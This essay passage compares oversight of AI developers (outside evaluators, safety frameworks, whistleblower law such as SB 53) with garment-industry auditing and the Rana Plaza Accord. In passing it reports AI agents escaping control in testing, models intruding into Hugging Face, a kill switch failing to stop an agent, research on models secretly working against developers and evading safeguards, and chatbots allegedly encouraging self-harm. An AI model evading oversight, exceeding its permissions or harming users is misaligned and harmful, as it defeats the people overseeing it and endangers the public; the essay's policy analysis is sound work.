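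Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It has three levels of access, and METR was the only organisation at the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. Organisations called "independent evaluators" can therefore have very different rights, even at the same developer.

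OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six has four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

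Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against rumour, but auditors often learn from conversations that the official records are wrong. An auditor who needed a factory's approval to report a worker's account of unpaid overtime would find few violations.

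Employees also have to be willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, even an evaluator who works in the company's offices could hear very little from employees.

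### Audits that developers cannot refuse

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does too. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". State law is beginning to go further. Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors.

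A legal duty to accept audits stops a developer from refusing one, but it does not by itself make the auditor independent. In the systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed, auditors always needed accreditation if the audited company chose and paid them. The American food regulator can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who approved a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness. If a registry of AI auditors had a similar power, a lenient auditor would risk losing its accreditation.

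Raji and colleagues would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay for the audit. If developers can shop around for auditors, the auditors will be under pressure to please them. Nester C., who owns a social auditing firm in Asia, told Human Rights Watch that factories talk to several firms before hiring one, to find out whether the auditor is "strict or flexible".

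## Harm that is present and harm that is only risked

An underpaid worker has still lost money if a lenient social auditor overlooks it, and may have a pay slip to prove it. When an evaluator overlooks a safety test that an AI developer skipped, probably nobody has lost anything yet. Sweatshop campaigns depended heavily on harm that had already happened, while critics of AI safety policies usually have to argue about harm that might happen.

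### What victims did for the campaigns

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied international campaigns on issues such as human rights, the environment and violence against women. They found that the most effective campaigns tended to concern either legal equality of opportunity or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a "short and clear causal chain" showed who was responsible. For example, activists held the World Bank responsible for the effects of projects it funded. They had more trouble blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger or food riots, because there were more steps between its policies and the harm.

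Keck and Sikkink observed that even the most influential environmental campaigns had stressed the vulnerable people who lived in the threatened places. They were describing a tendency and did not claim that campaigns without injured victims must fail.

Sweatshops fit the pattern well. In 1992, Jeff Ballinger published the pay slip of an Indonesian shoe worker named Sadisah, and readers could follow a short chain from Nike's order to her factory and her wage. Campaigners could also calculate such losses and propose a remedy. If a factory has underpaid 1,000 workers by 50 cents an hour for 40 hours of overtime, it owes each of them $20, or $20,000 in all. Campaigners can demand that sum and later ask the workers whether they received it.

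A skipped AI safety test is much harder to campaign against. It can lead to an attack with a biological weapon only if the model has a dangerous ability that the test would have found, and someone gets past the safeguards and manages to build and use the weapon. In most cases, at least one of these conditions will not be met. Until all of them are, campaigners have no victim to name and no sum to demand, and they may never learn whether their pressure prevented anything.

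### A breach that injures nobody

A locked fire exit endangers workers every day, but it injures nobody until there is a fire. Few people would call it a minor violation just because there hasn't been one yet. An AI developer's decision to skip a safety test can be serious in the same way. As a hypothetical example, suppose skipping the test adds a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Skipping it makes no difference in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, but on average it causes ten deaths.

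Nobody can measure that one in 100,000. The developer may sincerely believe that the true figure is close to zero, and it may be right. Some breaches are trivial, and Anthropic probably endangered nobody when it finished a round of tests three days late. A critic therefore has to explain what the missed test was meant to catch, because the absence of harm afterwards is poor evidence either way.

### Twenty pay slips and twenty releases

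Some simple statistics show how poor. Suppose a factory underpays 30 per cent of its workers, and an auditor draws 20 pay slips at random. Each slip has a 70 per cent chance of being correct, so the chance that all 20 look clean is

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008,

or about 0.08 per cent. An auditor who finds 20 clean slips can be fairly sure that the factory is not underpaying on that scale. This assumes that the slips are genuine and that the manager did not choose them. If he did, 20 clean slips show only that he could find 20.

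Now suppose that a developer has released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release carried the same independent risk *r*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *r*)²⁰. The usual way to set an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence is to find the value of *r* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 14 per cent per release. This is an upper limit, and anyone who knew how little the early models could do would have estimated a far lower risk. But that lower estimate would be based on knowledge of the models, and the clean record adds little support for it.

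Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes about 298 releases without a catastrophe, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is roughly 0.05. At one release a month, that is almost 25 years. Even a 1 per cent risk per release would give a developer an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in 20 releases.

The contrast is clearest when the same sample is used to tell a careful organisation from a careless one. The risks in this table are also invented.

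| What the observer checks | Chance of 20 clean results if careful | Chance if careless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay slips, with 3% or 30% short | 54% | 0.08% | About 680 to 1 |
| Releases, with a 0.1% or 1% risk of catastrophe | 98% | 82% | 1.2 to 1 |

Suppose an observer initially thinks that a factory and an AI developer are each as likely to be careful as careless. After seeing 20 pay slips with no problems, she should be more than 99 per cent sure that the factory is careful, but after 20 releases without incident, she should be only about 55 per cent sure that the developer is.

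Even these figures overstate how much a developer's clean record shows, because they are based on the assumption that every release repeats the same experiment. Later models are usually more capable. If the first 19 had no dangerous abilities and the twentieth carries a 10 per cent risk, the developer still has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, and most of that record concerns models that could not have caused a catastrophe. The releases are not independent either. If all 20 models rely on the same filter, one undiscovered flaw may affect them all.

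The calculation also assumes that everyone would notice a catastrophe promptly. A thief might wait a year before using a stolen model. Anthropic's policy covers sabotage by a model when that sabotage irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, and Anthropic notes there that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage nobody had noticed. Public releases are also not always the right thing to count, since OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

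Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide more data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. A low count could mean good control or poor monitoring, so a company that improved its monitoring might look worse for a while.

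An auditor with access to a developer's records could also check its compliance by sampling them, much as she would sample pay slips. If the policy calls for a safety review before every large training run, and the developer skipped 30 per cent of those reviews, a random sample of 20 runs would almost certainly include at least one run without a review. This check would work even though the harm is too distant for outcomes to be a good measure of compliance.

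### When compensation comes too late

Back pay works because the loss is money and the factory can afford to return it. Supplier codes also cover some harms that can't be repaired, such as a worker's death in a fire. AI safety policies are mainly about harms of this kind. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, in which millions of people would die and no court could compensate them.

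The cost may also exceed the company's assets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its policy, defined catastrophic risk as a risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or of severe harm or death to many people. A company worth more than a trillion dollars might survive a bill at the lower end of that range, but a larger one could bankrupt it.

A company can pay for damage only up to the value of its assets, which weakens its financial incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than that. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving out a safeguard adds a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and that the safeguard costs $5 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer worth $1.3 trillion, about Anthropic's market value in late November 2026, cannot lose more than that. Its own expected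 loss is at most $1.3 billion, so a company that cared only about money would leave the safeguard out.

When a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, the threat of liability gives it too little reason to take care. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It also arises in clothing, where a small factory may have too little money to compensate victims' families after a fire, though a brand with more money often stands behind it. Nobody could pay for a large enough AI disaster, so the safety work has to happen before anything goes wrong.

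### A building that passed its audit

The clothing industry has had to deal with that problem too. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed. The collapse killed at least 1,138 people and seriously injured more than 2,000, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Thirteen years after Rana Plaza disaster*. Workers had warned that the structure seemed unstable, but IndustriALL (2022), a global union federation, reports that their employer told them they would lose their jobs if they stayed away.

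*Benchmarking global supply chains* (LeBaron and Lister 2015) points out that the Rana Plaza building collapsed only months after it passed a compliance audit. Social audits did not cover structural strength, and until the collapse killed more than a thousand people, the hazard had caused no harm that an auditor could count. In this respect it was much more like the risk from an untested AI model than like underpayment, which an auditor can find on a pay slip.

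Less than three weeks later, brands and unions drew up an agreement aimed at the hazards themselves. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) put in charge a safety inspector who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that appointed the inspector, and its neutral chair came from the International Labour Organization. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

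The inspector's staff were to visit every covered factory within two years and write a report within two weeks of each visit. The factory's managers, its worker representatives and the brands would receive the report first, and the public would see it and any repair plan within six weeks. An inspector who found a severe and immediate danger had to tell all the parties at once. Workers could also refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, without losing pay, and could raise concerns in confidence.

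The brands had to make the factory repair each hazard on a compulsory timetable. If the factory closed for the work, it had to keep paying its staff for up to six months. A factory that refused to take part would receive a warning and eventually lose the brands' business.

Brands accepted costs as well. They agreed to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable for factories, which could include loans, joint investment or direct payment. They also promised to keep ordering from their main factories for at least two years, provided that this made commercial sense and the factories met their requirements. Each brand paid towards the inspections in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Under an ordinary supplier code, a factory that needed a new staircase might have had to choose between paying for it alone and hiding the problem from the auditor.

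### How much the Accord repaired

The first inspections found widespread dangers that earlier audits had left in place. Just Style reported that 97 per cent of the factories lacked safe means of escape and 91 per cent needed adequate fire detection and alarms. By March 2022, factories had completed 92 per cent of the initial repairs, according to International Accord (2023), and 401 had finished all of them. By May 2025, 744 factories had done so, although this count, from RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report May 2025* (2025), includes repairs that the council's engineers had not yet verified.

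The RMG Sustainability Council, which now carries out the inspections, also counts hazards that engineers found on later visits. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 156,325 findings at 1,773 factories up to 30 June 2026. Engineers had verified repairs for 81 per cent of the findings, or 88 per cent including repairs that factories had reported but nobody had yet checked. The Accord changed its method of calculation in January 2026, so the fall from 92 to 81 per cent does not show that factories became more dangerous.

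Inspectors also dealt with urgent hazards, including critical defects in 641 boilers. They had verified repairs to 51 per cent of these boilers, while 36 per cent were out of use awaiting repair and 13 per cent had been permanently shut down. A factory that shuts down a dangerous boiler loses production to prevent an explosion that has not happened. An AI developer makes a similar sacrifice when it delays a dangerous model.

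In April, International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026) acknowledged that hundreds of factories had not completed their repairs. After 13 years, almost 30,000 hazards still had no verified repair, and factories did not claim to have finished the work on nearly 19,000 of them. The current agreement was due to expire on 31 December 2026, and brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

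Deaths seem to have fallen too. Devex reported that fires killed 414 workers in Bangladeshi garment factories between 2006 and 2009. In 2018 a campaigner put the number of safety-related deaths since Rana Plaza at about 40. These figures need the same caution as a developer's clean record, because a single collapse can kill more people than decades of smaller accidents. The repairs are better evidence that factories became safer, because engineers can inspect a staircase before a fire happens.

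The Accord weakens the claim that harm in the apparel industry is present while harm from AI is only risked, and the wider record of supplier codes weakens it further. Vandenbroucke's review found more evidence of improvement in occupational health and safety than in wages or union rights, even though an unpaid worker is a much more obvious victim than one who might be hurt in a future fire. Factories apparently found it easier to fix hazards than to raise low pay.

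AI developers will find the Accord difficult to copy, though. Engineers know what makes a staircase safe, and inspectors could apply recognised standards to any factory in the country, but AI developers have no equivalent standards. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It adds that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good assessment. Without an agreed standard, nobody could publish an equivalent of the 81 per cent figure.

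The Accord also came after more than a thousand deaths. Prevention often begins after a disaster, and the garment industry survived this one and could be reformed. For the worst events covered by AI safety policies, waiting for a first disaster may be too late. A smaller incident may help prompt prevention, and OpenAI has called the intrusion into Hugging Face a "warning shot".

### Injured users

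AI also has alleged victims already. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the complaint describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. It also alleges that the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University used ChatGPT.

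On 14 October eight more states filed their own suits against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that dozens of private plaintiffs have brought similar claims and that no court has established the states' allegations. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, so the allegations may all predate those changes. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found some of the new protections did not work as intended.

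These cases have much of what Keck and Sikkink looked for. The alleged victims include children, some are named, and a reader can follow the story from a company to its product to a death. OpenAI can still contest how much its product contributed, because a person in crisis may have many other troubles, but the causal chain is far shorter than the one from a skipped test to a biological weapon.

The intrusions of 2026 fall between present and risked harm. Intruders entered the systems of Hugging Face and Services Australia, which is a present harm, but nobody reported an injury, and the larger worry is what a more capable model might do next time. California relied on both the harm and the risk when it sued OpenAI in November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claims that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable" and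 that OpenAI's conduct had put the public at risk. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

### What the safety policies leave out

A developer could follow its AI safety policy perfectly and still face most of the chatbot suits. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with other harms through its Usage Policy and its research on social effects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise concentrates on new risks of severe harm in three areas of capability. Neither company designed its thresholds for events like a teenager's suicide, terrible as that is.

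OpenAI's first framework came slightly closer to covering the chatbot cases, because it tracked models' ability to persuade. The company dropped that category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, an argument that thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found entirely unconvincing. OpenAI now includes harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet regulatory obligations. Even the old category would have fitted the suits imperfectly, because its highest threshold concerned models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests, whereas the states mostly describe a product that agrees too readily with people who are already vulnerable.

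The policies cover the intrusions better, but only partly. OpenAI's framework includes the risk that a model used inside the company will act against its developers' intentions. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only the cybersecurity category triggers the safeguards against this. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, which is close to the framework's main concerns, but the damage was far below hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. Its models' break-ins during tests fell well short of that, but they are evidence of how the models behave and how closely the company monitors them.

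Supplier codes and AI safety policies have nearly opposite gaps. A social auditor at Rana Plaza could check wages but overlook the risk that the building would collapse, while an AI developer can prepare for the risk of a pandemic but neglect a suicidal teenager already using its product. The alleged chatbot injuries are therefore a poor test of whether developers keep the promises in their safety policies. If the allegations are true, the injuries are better evidence of how a company treats warnings about a product that is earning money.

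The states have nonetheless linked the two kinds of harm. In its complaint, Idaho blames OpenAI for "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The eight states also want a court to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves, unless the company can ensure those models are aligned with human values. The injuries to users may lead a court to consider dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. But a court could accept everything the states allege about teenagers and order better protections for them without restricting self-improving models.

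## Who reports a breach

In a garment factory, the people who see a violation are usually the people it hurts. The families who have sued OpenAI know what happened to their relatives, but they cannot know whether the company skipped a test or weakened a safeguard unless someone inside it tells them.

### Workers as witnesses

A sewing worker whose pay slip leaves out two hours of overtime knows how long she worked. She gets the missing pay if her complaint succeeds. Hundreds of colleagues can usually confirm her story.

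The number of colleagues matters because an outsider needs only one of them to talk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 workers know about unpaid overtime and that each has a 1 per cent chance of telling a campaigner. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

If six employees of an AI developer know about a skipped test, and each has a 5 per cent chance of speaking, the chance is

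1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Each of the six would need a 57 per cent chance of speaking up for discovery to be as likely as at the factory. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, which overstates the chance of discovery at the factory, because a threat that frightens one worker will frighten the others too.

Reporting a breach isn't always in a worker's own interest, either. If the factory owes her $20 and dismissal would cost her a month's wages of $200, a complaint that is certain to succeed is worth making only if the chance of dismissal is below 10 per cent. A union can lower that chance by complaining for the whole workforce, so that no worker has to give her name. But China allows only unions that belong to a state-controlled federation, and managers in other countries sack organisers or threaten to close the factory. Vandenbroucke's review found no study in which a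 supplier code had strengthened freedom of association. That failure probably weakens the codes' other standards too, because workers without a union have more to fear from reporting a locked exit.

Fear for their jobs also helps explain why workers go along with the coaching that Transparentem described.

### From a complaint to a payment

The Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group that American universities helped to set up in 2000, investigates complaints from workers. It works with local workers' organisations, interviews people away from the factory, publishes its findings and takes no commissions from suppliers or brands.

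One of the consortium's largest cases began in March 2021, when the Brilliant Alliance factory near Bangkok closed. It had made underwear for Victoria's Secret and other brands. The factory dismissed about 1,250 workers without the severance pay that Thai law required, and the owner said it could not afford to pay. The workers' union protested, and the consortium and other campaigners pressed the brands. In May 2022 the workers received $8.3 million, an average of about $6,600 each, which Victoria's Secret financed through a loan to the factory's owner.

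The workers could prove what the factory owed them, and the brand had far more money than the factory. They had already lost their jobs, so their employer could no longer threaten to dismiss them. Someone still working at a factory takes a bigger risk by reporting a breach, and for a much smaller sum.

Other complaints meet more resistance. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) examines three disputes over wages and severance from the first year of the pandemic. In each, an independent investigation was complete before any of the auditing firms began work. In two, auditors or investigators still maintained that low-paid workers had freely given up money they were owed. In the third, at V.K. Garment in Thailand, the report accuses the auditing firm Intertek of writing up one audit in three different ways and violating workers' confidentiality. That dispute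 has gone to court in Britain. The report comes from a campaigning organisation, and the court may take a different view, but workers who expect auditors to disbelieve or expose them have little reason to talk.

### What an AI employee has to lose

Staff at an AI developer are well placed to notice a process breach. An engineer may know that her team ran only half the promised tests, or that a manager approved a model before the review was finished. But the breach doesn't reduce her pay, and she gets nothing if the company later runs the tests. If the model helped cause a pandemic, she would be in danger, but so would everyone else, and the pandemic may never happen. The likely victims of such a pandemic can't see what her team did.

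She alone bears any loss from speaking up. Much of her pay may be in shares that she receives only if she stays for several years. Suppose, again with invented figures, that her salary is $400,000 a year and she would lose $3 million in such shares if dismissed. If she won a retaliation case after a year, she could claim double back pay under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress. She would get $800,000 if the court counted only her salary. Reinstatement or compensation might cover some of the remaining loss, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe the case law on unvested shares as unsettled. They also point out that the bill does not protect immigration status, which leaves a strong deterrent for employees on work visas.

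Confidentiality terms can silence former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

Loyalty probably matters as well. An employee who believes her company is more careful than its rivals may worry that a scandal would mainly help them. Even if she is right, her silence could leave the public unaware of a serious breach.

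AI researchers have some advantages over garment workers. They have savings and valuable skills, and they can easily get attention. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. A sewing worker in Thailand usually needs an organisation like the Worker Rights Consortium to be heard abroad.

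### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

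Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to preserve that ability. He and his colleagues wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang, by contrast, said that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and told the company within minutes, according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

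OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company said, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

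Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. OpenAI may have good reasons it cannot publish, but a factory manager who sacks a union organiser usually finds another reason to give. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees. A colleague who doesn't know what Korbak is supposed to have done wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

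Koch, who campaigns for AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI has policed its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. The public evidence does not fully support this claim, but OpenAI could address part of the complaint by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

### Letters and resignations

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over safety, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to protect people who go public after other channels have failed. The letter did not itself report a breach.

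"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development, had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. Signing it was less risky than reporting a breach, because the signatories were calling for a policy alongside many others, not accusing their own managers of anything. The number of signatories shows that many employees are worried, but it is weak evidence that any of them would reveal a skipped test.

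Most of the prominent resignations of 2026 were also general warnings. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that in February Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let principles govern decisions. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence "and gambling with our lives".

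David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, came closer to describing particular failures. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his essay about leaving. He argued that OpenAI deals with safety problems only after they emerge, and cited the Hugging Face intrusion and a "kill switch" that had failed to stop an agent. But his main complaint was about the company's culture, and a company can have a poor safety culture while doing everything its policy literally requires.

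### Reports of a particular breach

One of the clearest specific reports came from Kokotajlo, who said publicly in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. The board was supposed to review such releases in advance. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then looked again and confirmed his account.

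This was a process breach, and outsiders did not notice it for more than a year. The test left no victim, and people in India who used Bing could not have known that the board existed. Kokotajlo was free to describe the breach because he had already left OpenAI and refused to sign its agreement. His position was a little like that of the Brilliant Alliance workers, who could complain without fear of losing their jobs.

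A few other reports fall in between. Reuters' two sources specifically alleged concealment in the case of the agents on a German website, but not necessarily a broken policy. OpenAI's researchers may have made the most effective kind of report when they raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, since the company acted before the release. The public often never hears about internal warnings that work, so a shortage of public whistleblowers doesn't prove that staff keep quiet.

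Kokotajlo's disclosure is a rare case in which an insider revealed a skipped safety review and the company later confirmed it. The best-known intrusion of 2026 came to light because Hugging Face noticed it.

### Workers whom AI has already injured

AI does have an injured workforce. Content moderators remove violent and abusive material from online platforms, and data annotators label the examples that models learn from. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators to settle claims that the work had harmed their mental health.

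Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid a contractor, Sama, to have workers in Kenya label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and those who spoke to the magazine said the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama said it had offered counselling.

Contract workers who review text for AI developers are in a similar position to garment workers. They know what they read and what they earned, and they work for a separate firm in a poorer country. A supplier code could cover their pay, hours and access to counselling. It would probably also have the usual problems of such codes, such as contractors hiding conditions from their clients and clients preferring not to investigate.

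The labels helped train a filter that kept such material out of ChatGPT, so the workers were injured while building a safeguard. But AI safety policies are about whether safeguards prevent catastrophic harm, and they contain almost no commitments about the people who build those safeguards. A developer could treat its annotators terribly without breaking its policy.

Annotators might occasionally notice a process breach. But suppose a policy promises that experts will label 10,000 dangerous requests to test a filter, and the contractor receives only 2,000. Each annotator sees only her own batch, and the contractor's manager may know the total but not what the policy promised. Someone at the developer would have to compare the two numbers. AI does have injured workers, then, but they rarely report breaches of AI safety policies.

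### Who can report under SB 53

SB 53 and California's older labour law protect two kinds of report. Any employee may report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, skipping a test that the framework requires can count as a violation. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so can making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

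Sometimes a developer creates a serious danger without breaking any law. SB 53 protects an employee who reports such a danger only if she is a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a stolen model and injuries after a developer loses control of one of its models. A court could read the definition broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or so narrowly that it includes only part of the safety team. An employee who reports without knowing which reading a court would choose risks having no protection under SB 53.

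The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law can cover a danger to one person. Such figures are hard for a company to estimate, and harder for a single engineer, who will usually know less.

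| Person | Can she safely report a breach of the published framework? | Can she safely report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes | Yes |
| Other employee | Yes | Not under SB 53 |
| Contractor | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Only if a court treats her as a covered employee |
| Outside evaluator | No | No |

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argued that SB 53 leaves the rights of other employees unclear. But the text, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, preserves their existing right to report violations, including violations of SB 53. Luskin's criticism is stronger for contractors and outside auditors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered contractors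 and board members, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer might still get some contractors covered.

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send them monthly updates on their reports and brief the board every quarter. A company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. The employee can also sue, which is probably the more serious threat, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

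The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate. METR is none of these, so Korbak's conversations with it would probably not have counted as protected reports. His warnings to his own managers might have counted if they concerned a catastrophic risk.

Anthropic meets its duties under SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not violate SB 53, so an employee who reports the breach to the state may not be protected. She might be protected if Anthropic had also misled the public about the risk.

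### Reporting inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy partly fills this gap. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, examined an earlier version. That version was written for employees and board members but also seemed to let research partners and evaluation organisations report breaches, which would make it broader than SB 53. People could report anonymously through software from an outside company. The policy did not cover other kinds of misconduct, which Anthropic handled under rules it had not published.

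Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March. It adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking is much easier than accusing a colleague, and especially useful when a rule is ambiguous, as OpenAI's was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

However, the policy is still a promise by the employer. Anthropic decides what counts as a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and an employee who believes the company has punished her for making a report may have to rely on state law, which has the gaps described above.

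### Reporting in Europe and Washington

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from a wider group, including anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models. AIWI confirms that this covers contractors. People can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim, the Commission's AI Office aims to describe its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The EU's law against retaliation was due to start covering reports about the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Before then, people who used the tool relied mainly on confidentiality. The tool is for breaches of the AI Act and practices that endanger health, rights or public trust, so a company's broken promise does not automatically qualify.

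The American bill would protect contractors and former employees nationwide. It would bar companies from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, and from forcing the dispute into private arbitration. Senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it in committee in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a separate proposal, also includes a section on retaliation, but it was only a discussion draft in June.

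Gitau and colleagues support the Senate bill but want several changes. The bill protects reports of illegal conduct only when the conduct breaks federal law, so it would not cover a breach of SB 53 unless the breach also created a substantial danger. Even then, the employee would have to show that the company failed to respond appropriately, and almost any response might give the company a defence. Researchers at evaluation organisations would have no protection against the developer, because they don't work for it.

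Nobody can yet say how often people use these channels. Neither the Commission's page about the tool nor Anthropic's public log of policy changes includes the number of reports received. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees. A low number could mean that developers are keeping their promises, or that employees are afraid to report breaches.

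## Who can punish a broken promise

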